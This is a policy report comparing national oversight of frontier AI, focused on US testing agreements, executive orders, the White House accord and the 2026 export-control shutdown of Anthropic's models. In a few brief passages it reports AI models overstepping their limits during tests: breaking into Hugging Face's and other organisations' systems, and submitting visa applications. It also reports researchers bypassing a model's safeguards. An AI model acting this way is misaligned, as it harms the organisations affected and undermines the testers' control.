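# National oversight of frontier AI: the United States compared with the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan

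## What it means for a government to control frontier AI

National oversight of frontier AI is a central government's supervision of the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan all regulate those companies lightly at the national level, and none requires a licence to release a model. Whether these governments control the technology depends on what counts as control, because a government with few rules on paper may still have ways to make a company comply, and a government with a statute may lack the staff to enforce it.

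Americans and Canadians call their central governments "federal" because those governments share power with states or provinces that pass their own laws. In the United States, federal law can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. The United Kingdom and Japan are not federations, so "national" is the word that fits all four countries.

### Frontier AI and who builds it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer adjusts during training on text, images and other data until the model can answer questions, write software or carry out tasks. General-purpose models can do many kinds of work, and the most capable of them at a given time are called frontier models. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes these as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced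 models", so the frontier moves whenever a better model appears.

Legislators need a firmer line, and they have tended to draw it in computing power. California's SB 53, a state law of 2025, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, while the European Union presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. Regulators use computing power as a stand-in for a model's capabilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) acknowledges that using capabilities themselves would be more direct, but people often discover those only after a model is trained or even released. A company knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts. A high threshold also exempts most of the industry, since only a few companies train at that scale.

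Nearly all developers, the companies that train frontier models, are American or Chinese. In its *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France and the United Kingdom. Companies produced 87 of the year's 95 notable models, and universities on their own produced one. OpenAI led with 19, ahead of Google with 12 and China's Alibaba with 11. "Notable" is a looser category than "frontier". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) applies the stricter Californian threshold to twenty jurisdictions, including the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, and finds no frontier developer in any of them as of 30 July 2026. Cohere in Canada and Mistral in France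 train general-purpose models, but both fall below that threshold on estimated computing power. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, and Stanford HAI counts its models as Google's.

Money and chips explain most of this. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the cost of training at the leading edge multiplies by two to three and a half every year. Most of the specialised chips are in American hands. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. China is a distant second partly because of American export controls, which require a government licence to send goods, software or technology abroad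 or provide them to foreign nationals. These controls limit how far the Chinese chipmaker Huawei can improve its products, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI computing power in 2026 as its American rival Nvidia. Chinese developers also have less income to spend, with the six leading ones earning about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

For every other country, this means that the important decisions about a model are made under another country's law. Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China "producer states" and the rest, to varying degrees, "dependent states".

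### Five questions about control

Government control of frontier AI involves five powers, and a government may hold some without the others. They are the powers to find out what developers are building, to test a model before release, to stop or restrict a model, to punish a developer or have victims compensated after harm, and to exercise authority over developers based abroad.

A government needs information about frontier AI before it can control it, and that information has become harder to get. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data or training time of several of their largest models. Governments can require companies to report information, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* groups the possible requirements into four kinds: notice before a frontier training run, details of the company's physical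 and digital security, reports of large data centres and large foreign cloud-computing jobs, and the results of safety tests. Notice before training is most useful to a government that might want to intervene, because after training the model exists and someone could steal it.

Pre-release testing, in which a government or outside body examines a model before the public can use it, lets officials see for themselves whether the model can, say, find and exploit flaws in software. But Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacks the power to act on its findings. Testing before release can also come too late to prevent harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation inside the company had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

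Stopping a model can mean refusing permission to train or release it, ordering its withdrawal, or limiting who may use it. In June 2026, a US Commerce Department export-control order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, which showed that a government can do this without an AI statute. Such an order works on a closed model, which the developer runs on computers it controls, because the developer can cut off customers. It does not work on an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, because anyone may already have a copy. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the best open-weight model in cyber capability, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models. If that lag holds, withdrawing a closed model for its hacking ability gives a government about half a year before an open-weight model matches it.

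Punishment and compensation come after the event, through fines, prosecutions or lawsuits by the injured. How soon a law can be enforced depends on what it forbids. Schwab and colleagues distinguish prohibitions on what a system can do, on how people use it, and on the harm that results. An authority that tests models can enforce a prohibition on capabilities before anyone is hurt, but it needs incident reports and courts to enforce a prohibition on outcomes. In their sample, rules about what people do with a system outnumber rules about capabilities nearly four to one, which they say means that enforcement has to wait until harm occurs.

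The four countries differ most in their ability to regulate developers abroad. A state with no frontier developer must govern models from companies that, in Schwab and colleagues' words, "it cannot license or tax". It can still set conditions for selling in its market, as the European Union does, though scholars disagree about how much effect this has. Schwab and colleagues report one argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and merely supply fuller paperwork in Europe. The opposing argument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that a separate version for each market would cost too much, so the European standard spreads. The United States has stronger tools. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, ranks export controls on chips first and jurisdiction over American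 companies that operate data centres abroad possibly second. It adds that Washington would probably have to negotiate the use of that jurisdiction with the host countries.

For any of these powers, it matters whether the rules are set in advance and whether a court can review how the power is used. Setting rules in advance lets a developer plan a training run around them and prevents officials from making up new demands to suit the moment, but rules written for earlier models may miss new dangers. Court review lets a developer ask an independent judge whether officials stayed within the law. A power with neither quality may well be the quickest to use in an emergency, but it is also the easiest to abuse and the hardest for anyone outside the government to predict.

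### The instruments, from promises to bans

Governments have a range of instruments for exercising these powers. They differ mainly in what happens when a developer says no.

| Instrument | How it works | If a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The developer promises, for example, to test its models or share the results | No legal penalty |
| Disclosure duty | The developer must publish or report set information, such as its safety framework, a written plan for finding and limiting severe risks | Usually a fine |
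| Incident-reporting duty | The developer must notify a public authority when a model has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm | Usually a fine |
| Mandatory testing | A government or approved outside body must examine the model | A fine or, where the law says so, no release |
| Licensing | The developer needs official permission to train or release a model | Training or release is illegal |
| Ban | The law forbids a kind of model, capability or use | Building or using it is illegal |

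Voluntary commitments are the most common instrument at the frontier and the easiest to get out of. They are enforced through reputation, contracts and pressure between companies, and *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the result as "a floor that binds only the signatories". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes the harsher criticism that developers write the commitments, define the risks, choose the tests, and revise the text when they like. Still, voluntary commitments have achieved some things that no law required. *Beyond Training* gives the example of reasoning traces, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Some developers let users see them, and a research consensus on using them to monitor models grew mostly out of voluntary work between companies.

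Disclosure duties are firmer but narrow. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* observes that California's SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents, but the law gives the state no authority over whether they deploy a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a licensing scheme under which only developers that submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier models. A government could also make access to the newest chips depend on taking part.

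Most national rules are not legally binding. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the provisions they mapped were in binding law, and that no jurisdiction they studied outside the European Union legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Their study does not cover the United States, which had a binding federal duty of its own for a little over a year.

### From Bletchley to the revocation of Biden's order

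Governments began to treat frontier AI as a subject in its own right in late 2023. On 1 and 2 November, the United Kingdom hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and China, and the European Union agreed the declaration quoted above. The Bletchley Declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. It said that developers had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and that governments would "encourage" them to be open about their plans. The declaration was not binding, and each country remained free to regulate in its own way.

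The same month, the British and American governments announced the first AI safety institutes, and Japan soon followed. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the three as technical government institutions. The British one, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests models but is not a regulator. The American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Canada also set up an institute. In November 2024, ten such bodies, including those of all four countries, launched an international network. In their mission statement, which Canada's industry department (ISED) published as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), they also called themselves "technical organisations".

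President Joe Biden had meanwhile gone further than any promise. The text of his order of 30 October 2023 is in the US government's official journal, as the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Biden told the Commerce Department to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control. Developers had to tell the government about

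- their current and planned training, and how they protected it;
- who held the model's weights, and how securely;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

Until the department set its own criteria, the duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report. A cluster at that threshold, running at full speed, would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

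The legal authority for requiring companies to report came from the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence, by subpoena if necessary. According to the Commerce Department's proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the department sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed to make them report every quarter, including on work planned for the following six months. Washington learned a good deal about what developers were building but less about testing, because the results came from the companies' own tests. The reporting duty also gave the government no power to delay or forbid a release.

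President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of others (Federal Register, 2025). The revocation halted both the proposed rule and the duty to hand over test results, according to *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, an article from the privacy association IAPP. Finished work, such as published guidance, was likely to stay unless agencies replaced it. Trump did not change the Defense Production Act itself. The reporting duty had been binding on developers, but it depended on a president's order, which the next president could revoke without the vote in Congress needed to repeal a statute. Congress had not passed a similar requirement. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* noted that Washington had struggled to advance AI legislation and that some states had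 started to write their own.

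## The United States: voluntary testing and the White House accord

The reporting duty Biden imposed ended in January 2025, but the federal government's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued because they rested on the companies' consent. Most federal oversight of frontier AI now works the same way. Officials ask for access to a model, the developer agrees, and no statute governs what either side does next. In 2026 the Trump administration added more arrangements of this kind: an executive order in June, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle in July, a review process in August and an accord with six companies in September.

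### What CAISI tests, and what follows a bad result

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Such memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. It also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

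The institute changed its name and some of its purpose under Trump. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the institute had been expected to turn from AI safety to AI acceleration, but it kept testing models and published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It had already renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the Commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI strategy.

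NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest public description of how the tests work. Developers give CAISI a model before releasing it, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards, such as training a model to refuse requests for malware, can hide abilities that someone who got around them could use, and CAISI wants to measure those abilities. Specialists from other agencies may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI can test the model again after release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

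If CAISI found that an unreleased model could break into an electricity company's network, it could tell the developer, and participating officials from other agencies would also know. The developer would then decide whether to fix the model, delay it or release it unchanged. NIST writes of "voluntary product improvements", and neither of its announcements sets a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. The announcements also give no count of models that developers changed or delayed after a test, so the figure of 40 evaluations shows that CAISI had access to models but provides little evidence of whether its tests influenced developers' decisions.

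CAISI has no legal powers of its own, but another part of the government could act on a bad result that CAISI learns of through its agreements. The Commerce Department enforces export controls, and in June 2026 it used them against two Anthropic models. A developer that expects such action has a reason to take CAISI's advice, but also a reason to share less, and the agreements carry no legal penalty for sharing less.

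CAISI's other means of influence was publishing its reviews of models. In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause these public reports while they carried out Trump's new executive order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models and sharing results within the government. A White House spokeswoman did not address the pause directly but said that numerous agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda.

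If the report is right, the pause hurt the public more than the government. Federal officials could still read the results, but members of the public, state regulators and companies buying AI lost an independent account of what the models can do. A testing body that cannot give companies orders depends heavily on the embarrassment its published findings can cause. According to the *Journal*, some officials complained instead that the new order gave another group work CAISI was already doing.

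### The June 2026 executive order

Trump signed the executive order, a presidential instruction to federal agencies, on 2 June 2026, less than two months after Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed an almost identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives. The signed order gives the government up to 30 days to examine a model, whereas an earlier draft would have given it 90, according to Gizmodo.

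Much of the order concerns defending government computers and other important systems. Its third section covers frontier models, and press summaries have often simplified its wording. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up two things.

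One was a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the NSA, the government's electronic intelligence agency, uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The lead agencies only consult NIST's director, so the order shifted federal testing away from NIST, a civilian standards body, and towards the security services. It also narrowed the scope of testing, because the threshold depends only on cyber capabilities. The ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model.

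The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered one;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the partners who get early access, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

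In the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports usually describe them as coming before public release. Trusted partners typically receive a model before the public does, so the government would see it before anyone else outside the company. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that handed over its model two days before sending it to partners would still meet the order's terms.

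The section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite this section of the order as authority for a licensing scheme, but the disclaimer does not rule out the government blocking a release. Agencies keep whatever powers they have under other laws, which a later clause expressly preserves. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic. Another clause, common in executive orders, states that the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer could not sue solely to hold officials to the disclaimer.

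In the only part of the order that involves punishment, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. Those offences and their penalties were already in federal law.

### The August review process

The 60 days ended on 1 August without an announcement. On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies at the White House to go over the framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish it. Public knowledge of the process therefore comes from people who attended the meeting or were told about it, and may be incomplete.

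By those accounts, the framework covers models that are closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a risk to national security. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing as saying that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or the risk. A developer may hand over such a model for up to 30 days, in a form as close to launch as possible. A mixed group of administration officials reviews the model, which is kept in a high-security environment that logs access in detail. The company's own employees have limited use of it during the review.

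That last condition would matter if the government applied it, because developers often use a new model internally well before releasing it. Nolan notes that earlier oversight proposals tended to miss this. The request for nearly finished models lets reviewers test something close to what customers will get, which makes their findings more accurate. But by then the company has already paid for training and probably has a launch date in mind, and reviewers learn little about risks that arose earlier in development.

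The exclusion of open-weight models is harder to defend on safety grounds. Developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model once it is released, so testing before release is the last chance to prevent harm. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) suggests that the administration wanted to help American companies compete with China. A voluntary American process would also have little influence over Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, whose open-weight models worry Washington most. But the exemption also covers American open-weight developers, which the government could easily ask to take part. Nolan found that some of them disliked the exemption because customers might prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

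Critics with very different politics objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, wrote that "We can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, said the framework does not work as a rulebook if only tech companies know what is in it. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, another think tank, complained that the United States had no "statutory, predictable process" and that a voluntary scheme for closed models left the uncertainty with a handful of companies.

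There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, because published test questions could help a hostile government learn what American agencies look for, or let developers train models to pass. The order classified the benchmark, but it did not require secrecy about which models the framework covers, who reviews them or how long a review lasts. Officials could have published those details without revealing the tests.

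### Gold Eagle and the meaning of "voluntary"

By the August meeting, companies and reporters disagreed with the White House about how much choice a developer had. The dispute was about Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House launched in July. Trump's June order had called for such a body to find and confirm flaws and coordinate the distribution of fixes. This work involves powerful models because the best ones find flaws quickly, but the order did not let the clearinghouse decide who may use a model.

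Anthropic had been choosing which organisations could use Mythos through an initiative called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. CNBC then reported, citing two sources, that both companies' partner lists would need explicit government approval, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Quartz (2026), drawing on the same CNBC report, described the plan as a central government body with authority over access to new models. A White House official disputed this, telling CNBC that companies take part voluntarily and that the government does not approve releases.

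The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the official denied approving releases, while the sources spoke of approving partners. The June order provides for the government and developers to choose partners together voluntarily. The remaining dispute is whether a company could give a partner access after the government had objected, which no public document settles.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 is better evidence because the company described it in public. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would begin with a limited preview for a small group of partners, and that it had told the government about their participation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved the release, and the model came out the next day. The government's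 request had kept the model from the public for nearly two weeks, although there was no order and no published test that the model had to pass.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that no single step created a licensing regime but that the steps together did. According to the paper, the government sets the standard, influences who gets early access and signals when a company may release a model, and every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The argument is harder to dismiss as partisan because Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also wrote of a "de facto licensing regime", which he called potentially more arbitrary than Biden's approach.

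The evidence for coercion is still indirect. OpenAI described a request, and it had its own reasons to be careful with this kind of model. Anthropic had chosen to restrict Mythos to selected organisations before the June order was issued. A developer might also value the government's help in finding vulnerabilities before criminals do. But OpenAI had wanted an open launch and gave it up two weeks after the Commerce Department acted against its main rival. At the least, a developer thinking of refusing had to consider that officials might use another legal power.

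This uncertainty gives the government more influence than its voluntary framework suggests, and also leaves the arrangement open to abuse. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration giving early access to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee, or delaying one company's model while a competitor goes ahead. It offers no evidence that either has happened. But because the rules are unpublished, outsiders might never find out if it did, and a developer that had "agreed" to a delay would have no formal decision to challenge in court.

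Government influence over American releases also puts American developers at a competitive disadvantage. On the day of CNBC's report, Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which matched or beat the leading American models on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules".

### The accord of 29 September

Over the summer, several developers admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. On 29 September, Trump met company leaders at the White House and published an agreement with them. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".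 These are almost certainly two names for one document, because both articles report the same meeting, the same companies, four similar points and the phrase "robust internal controls".

Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Musk was the sixth signatory, and some reports list his company as xAI and others as SpaceX. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

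The signatories set out four layers of protection inside each company. On 3 December they agreed dates for these layers. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House statement for the dates.

| Layer | What the accord recommends | Dates agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Track a model's abilities in sensitive areas such as biology, check that it behaves as intended, and stop it from launching cyberattacks | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
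| Internal team | Give a dedicated team responsibility for the controls | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Have an external auditor check that the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an audit |
| Board committee | Have an independent committee oversee the team, read the auditor's reports and supervise repairs | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

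The layers are meant to check one another. An auditor may find a weakness that the team running the controls overlooked, and the auditor's report reaches directors who do not run the company, even if managers would prefer to ignore it. Most large companies handle financial risk in much the same way. Carrying out all four would be a real change for a developer with weak internal procedures, but it may change less for the leading developers, since Deutscher notes that they had already adopted several of the practices.

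The accord is presented as a commitment, but its wording is mild. According to Deutscher, it "urges" developers to adopt the four sets of practices and states that they "should also implement" systems to block cyberattacks. Because "should" only recommends an action, a company that fell short could argue that it had broken no undertaking. The December dates are firmer because they specify what each company will do and when, although the companies only "aim" to meet the date for the board committee.

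Nobody outside the companies is responsible for enforcing any of this. Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and Trump described the agreement as "morally binding". Asked about bad actors, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency that can act against companies for deceiving the public. That power makes it the federal body best placed to pursue a company that advertised its safety controls and neglected them.

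The audit is the layer that most resembles independent oversight, but its terms are the least settled. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, observes that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that excludes the largest risks, and still meet its commitment. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would profit from stricter rules, but the accord does lack these definitions. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but federal law requires those auditors to be independent.

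Even a rigorous audit might never be made public. The auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and neither Deutscher nor Duball mentions any duty to publish them or send them to CAISI. If an auditor found that a model could escape its test environment, the government might learn of it only if the company chose to share the finding.

Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. The White House had not done so by early December. According to Duball, Trump still opposed federal legislation when the accord was signed.

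### What the Super Intelligence Force may do

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, less than a week after the signing. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI, and federal agencies must now use it in official documents.

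Within days, the Force took its first action, telling developers to report incidents and warning that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traced this action to an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Force had 120 days for its initial work, until February 2027. In December it obtained the dates for the accord.

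A president can create a task force without Congress, but cannot give it powers that no law provides. The Force can summon executives, ask for information, coordinate agencies and publicise a company's failure to cooperate. It cannot fine a developer for not reporting an incident, because Congress has passed no law requiring such reports. Biden used the Defense Production Act to make companies answer similar questions, but Trump's task force has so far relied on instructions. The December dates are part of what Semafor calls a "nonbinding accord" (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

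The Force's membership still gives a developer more reason to follow its instructions than the same requests from CAISI. Its members run departments that buy AI, hold intelligence about threats and can apply other laws to the company. For the same reason, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 when the government asked. But political attention could fade once the incidents of 2026 are no longer news, and a later president could dissolve the Force as easily as Trump created it.

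### Self-regulation and its critics

The accord's defenders see its reliance on companies as an advantage. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, regards it as a path to a self-regulatory standard for frontier AI and "in many ways a positive step", but accepts that other questions remain open. Speed is the best argument for this view. The companies went from an agreement to dated commitments in just over two months, and they can revise a technical standard whenever the models change. Congress has been slower. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier report from the House's own AI task force. Developers also know their models better than any official does. Trump made a similar point, saying outsiders would find it "very hard"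 to get into the models.

But knowledge inside a company does not always affect its decisions. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI disregarded staff concerns about the security of its models months before the break-in at Hugging Face. An internal team and a board committee might have forced managers to listen, as the accord intends, but they might also have given way to the same commercial pressure because they work for the same company.

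Shortly before the accord, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued against leaving safety to the industry in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, published by the Brookings Institution. He wants developers' decisions to serve the public interest. Developers may not ensure this on their own, because a developer keeps the profit from releasing a model early, while strangers bear much of the damage if the model is dangerous. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center made this argument to NPR in a passage that Duball quotes, and concluded that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies will reduce the risk.

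The best reply to Wheeler is that public officials do not automatically serve the public interest either. In 2026 they kept the review framework secret, reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing and influenced the release of a commercial model without stating their criteria. Giving them a statutory power to block models would make their decisions harder to resist, but not necessarily wiser. The Center for American Progress, which wants regulation, shares this concern. It proposes that any law allowing the government to restrict a model temporarily should also require disclosure, give companies access to the courts and perhaps let Congress overrule the decision. Unlike the present arrangement, such a law would constrain officials as well as developers.

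Some of the industry has moved in that direction. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for companies to evaluate their own models, for qualified outsiders to assess them and for the government to test the most advanced ones before release. Most of these elements already exist in voluntary form, through the accord and CAISI's agreements, one of which Microsoft signed in May. The company now wants government testing at the frontier to be "mandatory under the rule of law". Microsoft has some self-interest in the proposal, because a large developer can afford compulsory tests more easily than a small one. But it has also worked within the voluntary system and does not think that system is enough.

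## The United States: the June 2026 order that took two models offline

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence under export-control law to let foreign nationals use its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone within hours. The department withdrew the requirement eighteen days later without publishing its evidence.

### From release to shutdown and back

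Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was released to the public with filters that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that American officials, AISI in Britain and several private groups had tested Fable 5's safeguards before release. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had also approved the launch.

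Researchers at Amazon then bypassed some of the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify software flaws. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also develops its own AI. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Martijn Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. According to Anthropic, he gave no details of the security problem.

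The two sides disagreed about what had happened before the letter and how serious the flaw was. Alan Rozenshtein sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). David Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and that the company had refused. He said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the bypass had turned up minor, known flaws that other public models could find.

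Most of the public evidence supports Anthropic, though the company supplied most of it. Anthropic reported that every other model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the most worrying part of Amazon's findings. It also said that CAISI's researchers had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. The Commerce Department published no assessment of its own to compare with these claims.

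Company staff and officials met almost daily, and on 26 June Lutnick partly relented. He dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an approved list, their foreign staff, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline even though it had the stronger safeguards, which suggests that Lutnick cared more about who would use a model than about how well the company had protected it.

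Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant bypasses, and staff and computing power for official testing. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that nobody had explained which changes satisfied the department, particularly on access by foreigners. Anthropic had not excluded foreigners, so officials presumably accepted the filter, the promises or both.

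### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its authority over exports, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed regulations. BIS can write a general rule, which usually means publishing a draft and inviting comments, or it can send one company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once. BIS had earlier used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

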